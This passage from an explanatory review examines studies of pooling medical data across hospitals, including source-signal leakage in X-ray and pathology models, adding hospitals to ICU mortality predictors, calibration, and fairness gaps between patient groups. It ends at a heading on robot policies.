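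Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) ran a smaller experiment, in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, to test whether removing the source signal helps. They pretrained a small network on unlabelled images from NIH and CheXpert, then used NIH's labels to fit a pneumonia classifier to its features. On a third collection, RSNA, the AUC was 0.780, compared with 0.674 for a network pretrained only on everyday photographs. Yet a linear classifier given the network's features could tell NIH images from CheXpert images 98.9% of the time. Penalising source signal reduced that to 85.0%, but the AUC on RSNA fell to an average of 0.724 and varied widely between runs.

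The improvement from 0.674 to 0.780 is weak evidence for pooling because Bouaziz and Chebouba did not compare their network with one pretrained on X-rays from a single hospital. The test hospital was also not really unseen, since RSNA's images are NIH images with new annotations.

### Pathology models and the medical centre

The evidence is stronger in pathology, where models examine scanned slices of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so their slides look slightly different. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pretrained models on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using features from the model Phikon-v2 correctly identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

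They also measured whether each model's features group images more by cancer type or by centre. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, so an image's neighbours were more likely to share its centre than its cancer type. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

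This signal caused mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours and, when the answer was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They used breast and colon cancer images from all five centres, so by chance 20% of those neighbours should have come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. They had selected the same number of slides from each centre for both cancers, so the centre did not predict which of the two a patient had. Source signal can therefore mislead a classifier that relies on overall similarity, even when the data are balanced. A classifier that learns which features to ignore might make fewer of these mistakes.

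A larger study in June 2026 reached similar conclusions. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led it, researchers tested 20 pathology models on about 100,000 images from 34 centres. They could identify the hospital an image came from using the models' features, with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because the image came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

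More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the 20 models' robustness scores had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, so even the best model was not fully robust. BIFOLD adds that the best performers included larger models trained on more diverse data. Since model size, data quantity and diversity tend to rise together, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from adding hospitals.

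Developers can reduce the signal further after pretraining. In the 20-model study, combining stain colour normalisation with a correction of the features for differences between centres still left some loss of accuracy across centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against stain and scanner differences raised the robustness score of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores tended to converge at about 0.9, and how well the features separated tissue types changed only slightly.

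## Adding hospitals to an intensive-care mortality model

An intensive-care unit that wants to predict which of its patients will die usually has some records of its own, and if another hospital offers more, it has to decide whether adding them will improve those predictions. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this decision in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals.

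They picked the 12 hospitals with the most usable records and took 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing. Three kinds of model used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die: logistic regression, which adds up evidence from each measurement; boosted decision trees; and an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in time order. Compton and colleagues had tested their X-ray models on both hospitals in each pair, but this study measured performance only on the original hospital's patients.

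### The effect of one more hospital

Shen and colleagues first replaced each hospital's training records with another hospital's. This usually lowered the AUC, sometimes by a lot. Training logistic regression on hospital 199's records instead of local records raised the AUC by 0.06 at hospital 73 and lowered it by 0.04 at hospital 338. Hospital 73 may have gained because its mortality is only 1.9%, so its own 1,500 records include fewer than 30 deaths.

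They then kept each hospital's own records and added records from another hospital. Again, the same source could help one hospital but not another. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Sources that worked well as replacements also tended to work well as additions, with a correlation of 0.47.

Adding a hospital also doubled the number of training records, so the gain of 0.08 does not show that variety helped. The loss of 0.01 is small compared with the noise in such tests. Mortality at the other hospitals is typically 5–10%, so 400 test patients include 20 to 40 deaths, and the ranking of a single patient can change the AUC by 0.025 to 0.05. Shen and colleagues averaged their results over 25 data splits, which reduces this noise but may not remove it.

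Swapping training hospitals produced correlated changes in AUC across models. The correlation was 0.76 between logistic regression and boosted trees, and 0.47 between boosted trees and the LSTM. Whether one hospital's records suit another therefore depends largely on the data rather than the choice of model.

### When an added source moves the pool away from the target

Shen and colleagues also prove a lemma about when a new source makes the training data less like the target hospital's. Let δ be an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a developer adds n_new records from a new source, which brings the pool to n records. The enlarged pool is at least as far from the target as the old one if

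δ(new source, target) − c × n / n_new ≥ δ(enlarged pool, target)

Here c is the size-weighted average divergence of the individual sources from the target, minus the enlarged pool's divergence from the target. It is never negative, because a mixture cannot be further from the target than its sources are on average. A large c means the sources differ from the target in ways that offset each other, like the two photographers' backgrounds.

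Suppose that half of the target hospital's patients are surgical and that nothing else differs between hospitals. For a single yes-or-no feature, one f-divergence is the difference in proportions, so a pool with 20% surgical patients is 0.30 from the target. Adding an equally large source with no surgical patients, which is 0.50 from the target, lowers the pool's share to 10% and increases its distance to 0.40. Here c is zero and 0.50 exceeds 0.40, so the condition holds, and the pool has moved away from the target. If the new source instead has 70% surgical patients, the enlarged pool has 45% and is only 0.05 from the target. In that case c is 0.20 and the condition fails.

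The proof uses the fact that the old pool is no further from the target than its sources are on average. Removing the new source's share from the overall average distance gives the average for the old sources, and rearranging gives the condition.

The lemma is less useful for planning than it looks, because a developer can't calculate c without already knowing how far the enlarged pool is from the target. With only two sources, the condition is just a rearrangement of the conclusion.

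The lemma also leaves out the benefit of having more data. A hospital that begins with its own records starts at a distance of essentially zero, so adding any source that differs from it increases that distance. Yet hospital 243 gained 0.08 from hospital 443's records. Shen and colleagues connect divergence to performance only through an upper limit on error, like the general bound in the worked model.

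### Choosing hospitals that are hard to tell apart

To choose sources in practice, Shen and colleagues train a classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's. For each of the candidate's patients, the classifier estimates the probability that the patient came from the candidate, and the average of these probabilities is the candidate's score. The score is about 0.5 if the two hospitals look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. Shen and colleagues favour candidates with low scores. The method needs few records, since scores based on 50 patients had a correlation of 0.955 with scores based on 2,000.

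Across all pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC from training on the candidate instead of the target, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. It still did better than comparing the hospitals' patients by age, sex, race and mortality, which had no significant correlation with that change.

Adding whether each patient died to the classifier's inputs made almost no difference to this correlation. That does not rule out concept shift, because the classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up separate contributions from each measurement and from the outcome. It would largely miss a measurement that predicts death at one hospital and survival at the other.

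The table shows what happened when they used the score to choose three additional hospitals for hospital 199, again with logistic regression.

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals (300, 458 and 167) | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three furthest hospitals (73, 252 and 443) | 0.826 |

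The paper's sentence reporting these results calls both groups of three "worst", but the surrounding text shows that 0.855 belongs to the closest three. The three enlarged training sets are the same size, so the 0.029 difference between the closest and furthest hospitals comes from which records the sets contain.

This result may not come from similarity, though. The same three hospitals were the closest to hospital 443, the other hospital in this test, and hospitals 73 and 252 were among the furthest from both. Some hospitals may be better sources of training data whichever hospital the model is for. Hospital 73, for example, may be a poor source because it contributes very few deaths. Adding the closest hospitals also worked well with the other two models, but with the LSTM, adding even the furthest three slightly improved results at hospital 443.

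Accuracy fell more when Shen and colleagues predicted incomes from census data. Adding 12,000 people from California to a training set of 4,000 from South Dakota lowered accuracy in South Dakota by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five models. Only XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, had no significant loss. But the same addition improved accuracy on a test set drawn from all the available states, for example from 76.8% to 78.4% for logistic regression.

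### Racial groups at hospitals 443 and 199

Adding the three closest hospitals narrowed the gap between racial groups at hospital 443 but widened it at hospital 199. At hospital 443, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.833, and the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 0.329 to 0.050. At hospital 199, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.500 and the gap grew from 0.198 to 0.448, even though the overall AUC improved. The mixture of hospitals left the AUC at hospital 199 unchanged and widened the gap at hospital 443 to 0.414.

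Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the result at hospital 199. The accuracies there would fit a group of four patients, with the model right about three before the addition and two after it. The accuracies at hospital 443 would fit a group of 12, with seven right before and ten after. Groups this small are plausible in a test set of 400, since the share of Black patients ranges from 1% to 53% across the hospitals. These results are too noisy to show whether pooling helps or harms minority patients. A 2026 follow-up examines that question in more detail.

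### Pooled models at unseen hospitals

A hospital with no usable records has to rely on a model trained elsewhere, but researchers often don't test their models on outside data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review, found that only 84 of 572 studies had done so.

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases: eICU, MIMIC-IV from a Boston hospital, AUMCdb from Amsterdam and HiRID from Switzerland. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each task, the table shows the databases where local training gave the lowest and highest AUC.

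| Task | Test database | Trained on its own data | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 |

The local model did better in every row, usually by 0.03 to 0.05. The comparison with local training matters because some databases are easier to predict than others. The pooled sepsis model had a higher AUC on MIMIC-IV than the local model had on eICU, but it was worse than a model trained on MIMIC-IV.

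The pooled model usually did about as well as the best model trained on one other database, with some exceptions for kidney injury. With pooling, a hospital therefore doesn't have to guess which single source to use. A bad guess can greatly reduce performance. For example, moving the kidney-injury model from AUMCdb to eICU lowered its AUC by 0.21.

However, eICU supplied more than half of the stays in every pool that included it, and models trained on eICU or MIMIC-IV alone already transferred relatively well. Much of the pooled model's success may therefore come from eICU, a single dataset that itself covers 208 hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that training on more hospitals helps because at least one is then more likely to resemble the new hospital.

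In the Netherlands, pooling data from two hospitals barely improved predictions at a third. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, predicted whether patients would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They trained on 19,417 patients from OLVG in Amsterdam and 10,092 from Maasstad in Rotterdam, then tested on patients from Amsterdam University Medical Center. The AUC there was 0.697 for the Maasstad model, 0.705 for the OLVG model and 0.711 for the pooled one. A model trained at the university hospital scored 0.765. Pooling closed only about a tenth of the gap between the OLVG model and the local one, and the gain of 0.006 is about the size of the variation between test runs.

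At both hospitals in the pool, the pooled model had the same AUC as the hospital's own model, 0.709 at Maasstad and 0.740 at OLVG.

Most of the gap at the university hospital involves comparisons between patients recovering from heart surgery and other patients. The pooled model's AUC was about 0.015 below the local model's within each of these two groups, but 0.054 below when the groups were combined. About half of the pairs used to compute the combined AUC contain one patient from each group. By a rough calculation from the group sizes and outcome rates, these mixed pairs account for more than four-fifths of the loss.

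The pooled model underestimated the difference in risk between heart-surgery patients and other patients at the university hospital. It predicted average risks of 6.8% and 9.3%, but 2.2% of the heart-surgery patients and 9.2% of the others died or returned. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so the model's only training data on these patients came from OLVG, where 4.3% of them died or returned.

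### Good rankings and bad decisions

Reducing all the pooled model's predictions by the same factor would not fix its overestimates for heart-surgery patients, because its predictions for other patients were already right on average. A hospital that intervenes when predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold would flag too many heart-surgery patients, even though the model ranks them by risk almost as well as the local model does. Rockenschaub and colleagues also found that their pooled models often overestimated risk at unseen hospitals.

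A sleep study shows how far ranking and decisions can diverge. In *ActiTect*, Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026) used wrist-worn motion sensors to detect REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, often years before they develop Parkinson's disease. They trained one model on 78 people from a single German study and another on a pool that also included Danish recordings, then tested both on recordings from Oxford.

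| Result at Oxford | German data only | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.838 | 0.853 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for people with the disorder and one for people without it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Pooling slightly improved the ranking but made the decisions and the predicted probabilities worse.

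The reported scores imply that, of 80 recordings from people with the disorder, the German model correctly flagged 69 and the pooled model 75. But of 25 recordings from healthy people, the German model wrongly flagged six and the pooled model ten. The pooled model flagged more recordings in both groups, which suggests its cut-off was too low for Oxford. Raising the cut-off might recover the lost accuracy, but choosing a new one requires some labelled recordings from Oxford.

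Bertram and colleagues suggest that pooling regularised the model more strongly and produced a compromise that suited no single dataset perfectly. The direction of the effect varies. In a Danish test that included people with Parkinson's disease, the pooled model had a lower AUC than the German model (0.828 compared with 0.938) but a higher balanced accuracy (0.815 compared with 0.759). Only 15 of the recordings in that test came from people without the sleep disorder, so both differences are uncertain.

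### How many local patients make outside data unnecessary

A hospital with labelled records can train its own model, with or without outside data. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured how many local patients a university hospital in Dresden needed before outside data stopped helping. They trained mortality models on 250 to 16,000 Dresden patients, alone or combined with 55,832 patients from MIMIC-IV, and tested every model on other Dresden patients.

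The outside data helped only when there were few local patients. Training on local data alone became consistently better at about 500 local patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for an additive model that fits a separate curve to each measurement, and 4,250 for XGBoost. More flexible models need more examples, so they still benefit from outside data at larger local sample sizes. The results for predicting long stays and readmission were similar.

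Some measurements had different relationships with mortality at the two hospitals. Models trained on MIMIC-IV associated a lower concentration of inhaled oxygen with a higher risk of death, while models trained in Dresden associated it with a lower risk. Bohlen and colleagues think that the hospitals recorded patients without ventilators differently, with Dresden entering ordinary air as 21% oxygen. The relationship between albumin, a blood protein, and mortality was also reversed, even though albumin values had similar distributions at both hospitals, so comparing distributions would not have revealed the problem. Heart rate had nearly the same relationship with mortality in both places, with the lowest risk at 70 to 80 beats per minute.

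These reversals are a form of concept shift, so more MIMIC-IV patients would not correct them. Plain pooling also gives the local hospital's data little influence. Even with 4,250 Dresden patients, MIMIC-IV supplied 93% of the training data.

A hospital can give its own patients more influence over a model by training it on outside data first and then adjusting it with their data. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) did this with nine databases covering about 400,000 patients. They trained boosted decision trees to predict kidney injury, circulatory failure and two blood measurements, with a penalty on differences in average error between databases. To adapt a model, they kept the structure of each tree and used local patients' data to update the values at the ends of its branches.

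As the number of local patients grew, the best approach shifted from using the outside model as is, to adapting it, to training on local patients alone. For five of the six databases considered most similar, the unadapted outside model performed as well as one trained on roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. Outside data stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Some of these figures are extrapolations, because most of the databases have fewer than 50,000 patients.

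Those thresholds are much higher than Dresden's 4,250. This may be partly because Londschien and colleagues adapted the model instead of merging the records, but they also had more outside databases and different tasks. They cite earlier work by several of the same researchers, which found that quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data.

Outside data helped much less at a hospital with very different patients. At a Chinese children's hospital, the model trained on outside data predicted the two blood measurements only as well as a model trained on about 100 of the hospital's own patients.

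## Whether pooling helps every patient group

In the eICU study, the racial groups were too small to show whether pooling helped or harmed them. The best-known evidence that pooling narrows the gaps between patient groups comes from chest X-ray collections, which are much larger.

### Narrower gaps in merged X-ray collections

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and a merger of all three, which had 707,626 images. For each label, they measured the gap between the patient groups with the highest and lowest true positive rates (the share of sick patients that a model detects). They then averaged these gaps over all labels.

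| Data used for training and testing | Average gap between the sexes | Average gap between five age groups |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.190 | 0.413 |
| CheXpert | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| All three merged | 0.045 | 0.215 |

The merged model had the smallest gap in both columns. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that combining large datasets reduces bias from how each one was collected.

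However, each model was tested differently. The merged model predicted only the eight labels that all three collections share, while the others predicted 14. Emphysema was among the labels left out. The NIH model had an age gap of 1.00 for emphysema, meaning it found every case in one age group and none in another, but that gap probably reflects a handful of patients. Without emphysema, the NIH model's average age gap would be about 0.37, still well above the merged model's.

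The merged test set can also hide gaps between groups. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick women and 70% of sick men at one hospital, and the reverse at another hospital of the same size. In the merged data it detects 75% of each, so the gap is zero, although it is ten points at both hospitals. Larger test groups also shrink the measured gap, because noise tends to inflate the difference between the best and worst of five rates, and larger groups have less noise. To show that pooling narrowed the gaps, the researchers would have had to test a model trained on the merged data and a model trained on a single source on the same hospital's patients.

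The merged result covers only sex and age. Only MIMIC-CXR had data on race and insurance, and its average gap was 0.226 between racial groups and 0.100 between insurance types.

### Patients whom the merged model still misses

The average gap can shrink while the same groups still fare worst. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the underdiagnosis rate as the share of sick patients whom the model labels "no finding", meaning that the image shows no disease. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to see first would make these mislabeled patients wait.

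In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the merged data, women again had the highest rate by sex, and patients under 20 had the highest by age. MIMIC-CXR supplied 53% of the merged images, so its pattern strongly influenced the result. In NIH, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had only 37 test samples from that age group.

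The patient groups whose disease was missed most often also had the fewest false alarms. Random mistakes would raise both kinds of error, so the researchers concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these patients.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, object that differences in prevalence could produce the same pattern of underdiagnosis. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7–9% of White, Asian and Black women over 40, but 14–21% of those under 40. A model that detects a patient's age from the image will give younger women higher "no finding" scores. With one cut-off for everyone, it will miss more younger women who are sick and raise fewer false alarms about those who are healthy.

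Patients are still missed under this explanation, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs. But it changes the remedy, because developers can correct for differences in prevalence by resampling the data or adjusting cut-offs. If doctors had overlooked disease in some groups, the labels would be wrong, and Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only remedy. The test labels would contain the same mistakes, so a model that correctly found the overlooked disease would be scored as wrong. Pooling datasets would not correct either problem if every dataset had it.

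Large gaps between age groups also remain in later models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differ by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group has more than 25,000 images, so chance can't explain a gap of that size.

### Adding one hospital's records, group by group

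In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied how adding one source of intensive care data affects each racial group. Two of them had worked on the earlier eICU study. For each of 12 eICU hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 of the hospital's records and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 training records, either from another hospital or from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for each group.

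With logistic regression, every source added at hospital 458 raised accuracy overall and for both White and Black patients, but almost every one lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, additions raised accuracy overall and for White patients, but sometimes lowered it considerably for Black patients and those recorded as "Other". These losses did not show in overall accuracy because White patients made up 63% of the records at hospital 458 and 86% at hospital 420.

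The losses are less certain than their consistency suggests. Hospital 458 recorded 132 of its 2,456 patients as "Other", so a test set of 400 would include about 21 of them. With so few, one more mistake lowers the group's accuracy by nearly five percentage points. If the true accuracy is 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points with 21 patients and still about 5 points with all 132. Tan and colleagues used five-fold validation, which tests more of the 132 patients but can't add new ones.

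A dozen falls in accuracy are not independent evidence, because all of the enlarged models are compared with the same starting model. If that model happened to do well on this small group, nearly every alternative will look worse. At hospital 420, accuracy for the smaller groups sometimes fell even when the added records came from the same hospital. A shift between hospitals can't explain those falls, so they must come from chance or from the model fitting the majority better and the minority worse.

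The same caution applies to gains. With the LSTM, adding outside data greatly improved accuracy for Black patients at hospitals 338 and 199, while overall accuracy barely changed or fell. But those hospitals had only 41 and 42 Black patients in total, so a test set of 400 would include about six or seven.

AUC is unreliable for small patient groups. At hospital 167, every addition of another hospital's data raised the overall AUC and lowered it for Black patients. But a test set there would include only about 29 Black patients. If 5–10% of them died, as is typical of these hospitals, the group's AUC would depend on how the model ranked the one to three patients who died. In some test splits, every patient in a group had the same outcome, so the group's AUC could not be calculated.

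Tan and colleagues found similarly uneven effects in MIMIC-IV when they treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources and predicted death in hospital. The largest fall for any group was 4.2 percentage points, after they added emergency records to urgent ones, but that group had fewer than 20 patients among the urgent admissions.

### Three rules for choosing a source

To help a particular group, a hospital might choose the data source where that group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients in that group most resemble the hospital's own. Earlier research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers (2022)* gave some reason to expect the first two choices to work, because removing a group's images from the training data often made a model worse for that group.

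To test the rule about shares, Tan and colleagues compared the change in a group's share of the training data with the change in accuracy for that group. To test the other two rules, they added up to 1,000 patients, all from that group. They measured similarity with a classifier trained to distinguish the two hospitals' patients, as in the earlier study. With logistic regression, none of the three measures had a statistically significant relationship with the change in accuracy for any racial group they examined.

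One reason is that all three rules treat members of a group as interchangeable. Adding Black patients from another hospital increases the group's numbers, but that hospital may treat different illnesses, record measurements differently or have a different death rate. The model can then learn a relationship from the added data that is wrong for the target hospital, even though the group's share has increased. The similarity rule is meant to account for this, but its score summarises every measurement at once, so two groups of patients can score as similar and still die at different rates.

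The rules also don't account for which hospital is the target. Almost any added data helped at hospitals 443 and 252, while outside data had little effect or did harm at hospitals 199 and 73. Tan and colleagues conclude that knowing the target hospital may matter more than knowing the source of the added data.

These failures don't prove that the rules are useless, because even a good rule will correlate weakly with a small group's accuracy when that accuracy is mostly noise. In MIMIC-IV, each correlation rested on only nine combinations of departments, so it had to exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The correlations between a group's share and its accuracy ranged from −0.62 to 0.58 across five groups. With the LSTM on eICU, all three rules were significantly related to accuracy, but only for Black patients. A hospital couldn't have known in advance that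 the rules would work for that combination of model and group.

### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues found a better explanation in how often the model predicts the outcome for each group. They define the mean discrepancy as the absolute difference between the share of a group's patients whom the model labels positive and the share who are positive. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths, the mean discrepancy is 0.06.

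This limits the model's accuracy. Let FP be the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed deaths and n the number of patients. The predicted number of deaths exceeds the true number by FP − FN, so

mean discrepancy = |FP − FN| / n ≤ (FP + FN) / n = 1 − accuracy

In the example, the model must make at least six mistakes, so its accuracy can't exceed 94%. Adding a source with a different death rate can change how many deaths the model predicts, and so raise or lower the maximum accuracy for each group. In eICU, groups with larger discrepancies had lower accuracy. When an added source reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, that group's accuracy tended to rise.

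This correlation is partly arithmetic. When deaths are rare, a model that seldom predicts death makes few false alarms, so nearly all its mistakes are missed deaths. The discrepancy then nearly equals the error rate, so the two rise and fall together. Removing the discrepancy doesn't guarantee better predictions, though. Suppose the four deaths that the model predicts are all correct. If it flags six more patients at random, it will predict ten deaths and the discrepancy will be zero. But most of those six will be survivors, and accuracy will fall from 94% to about 89%.

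Tan and colleagues propose adding the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the group a hospital wants to help. Finding that source requires training a model with each candidate and checking its predictions on the target hospital's own patients. A hospital with labelled records for those patients could compare accuracy directly, so the discrepancy is more useful when the hospital knows how many patients in a group died but can't link each death to a record.

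### Recalibration

Recalibration is meant to correct a model's probabilities after training. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted probability with an adjusted one without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted the correction to 200 held-out records with the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group.

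| Added source | Recalibrated | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Recalibration helped White patients in all three cases. Tan and colleagues write that combining it with data addition also improved the worst outcomes, but their figures show this only for White patients. With the worst source, the loss for patients recorded as "Other" nearly quadrupled. This is probably because most patients at most of these hospitals are White, so they largely determine a correction fitted to 200 records. A group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute about ten of those records.

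Tan and colleagues also argue that choosing a good source matters more than recalibrating, because the best source without recalibration nearly always outperforms the worst source with it. But they identified the best source from the test results, and the best of a dozen noisy scores will be high partly by luck. A hospital choosing a source in advance should expect gains closer to those in the median row, where no group gained more than 2.2 points.

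### Fairness at a new hospital

Even if developers close the gaps between patient groups at every hospital in a pool, the gaps may reappear at a hospital outside it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to identify an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no disease. They used ordinary training and five alternatives, including methods that give more weight to disadvantaged groups or remove demographic information from a model's features. They then tested the models on MIMIC-CXR and on a merged set of five other collections. They measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a model misses disease.

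The special methods worked well in the original data. When detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and some of the special methods closed it with little loss of AUC.

Models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also had a higher AUC on other datasets, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, Yang and colleagues examined the correlation between models' fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR and their gaps elsewhere. It ranged from 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid, to −0.50, for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5.

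In one of their examples, a model trained on CheXpert to recognise healthy patients missed disease about equally often in men and women in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital, its rate of missed disease rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. A developer with only CheXpert data could not have measured this gap.

In 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Removing such information during training also worked better than the other methods.

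Yang and colleagues trained each model on a single source, so their results don't show whether a pooled model's fairness would transfer more reliably. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton quotes Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, who advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients and to train their own models when they have enough data. The same shortage of patients as in eICU limits that evaluation for small groups.

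### Which groups to balance

Balancing the training data by sex can fail to fix a model that performs worse for one sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model for which this happened. Later research found that the model was using chest drains and electrocardiogram wires as shortcuts, and that these were not equally common in men and women. The model did equally well for both sexes once the test images were balanced for drains and wires.

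Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. In their X-ray version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. With equal numbers of each sex, it matched in 87.5% overall. Balancing by sex changes nothing, because the sexes are already balanced. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis reduces the match to 50%, so the pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis.

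The table compares these choices on test data where the shortcut didn't work, averaging the results of two methods that reweight groups. "Attribute" is the characteristic, such as sex, that shows the gap.

| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy on the worse-off group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Attribute | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Shortcut and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Shortcut, label and attribute | 0.792 | 0.020 |

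Balancing by the attribute alone barely changed this average, and it lowered the overall AUC in 10 of 16 experiments across all methods and datasets. Balancing by the attribute, shortcut and label together gave the best result. Without the attribute, only a fifth of the images that break the shortcut come from the sex in which it is stronger.

The researchers knew the shortcut in this experiment because they had built it in, but a hospital usually doesn't know the shortcuts in its data. Its records may not even include whether an image shows a pacemaker. The labels don't have to be perfect, however, since the reweighting methods still beat ordinary training when many of the group labels were wrong.

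Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer a way to predict whether a group's share of the training data will affect its accuracy. They start with a trained network and measure how differently its features represent two groups of patients with the same diagnosis. Call this difference ε. It is the largest gap between the groups in the probability of any set of feature values, so it is 0 if the groups look identical to the network and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose developers then fit two classifiers to these features, using data that differs only in the mix of groups. Alloula and colleagues prove that

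change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can't move either group's accuracy by more than two percentage points. A large ε doesn't guarantee that the mix matters, but in the experiments the mix usually did matter when ε was large.

One study varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. On MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the training data included only older patients or none. In a collection of skin images, leaving out one of the original sources lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10%. With two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points.

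This may help explain why a group's share was such a poor guide in eICU, though Tan and colleagues used different kinds of data and models. It also suggests that developers assembling an X-ray pool may help each group more by including different views, procedures and sources than by matching the proportions of men and women. But Alloula and colleagues replaced examples instead of adding them, and their groups were broad. A model may be insensitive to the overall share of non-white patients but still depend on how many come from one community.

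## Robot policies trained on many laboratories' demonstrations

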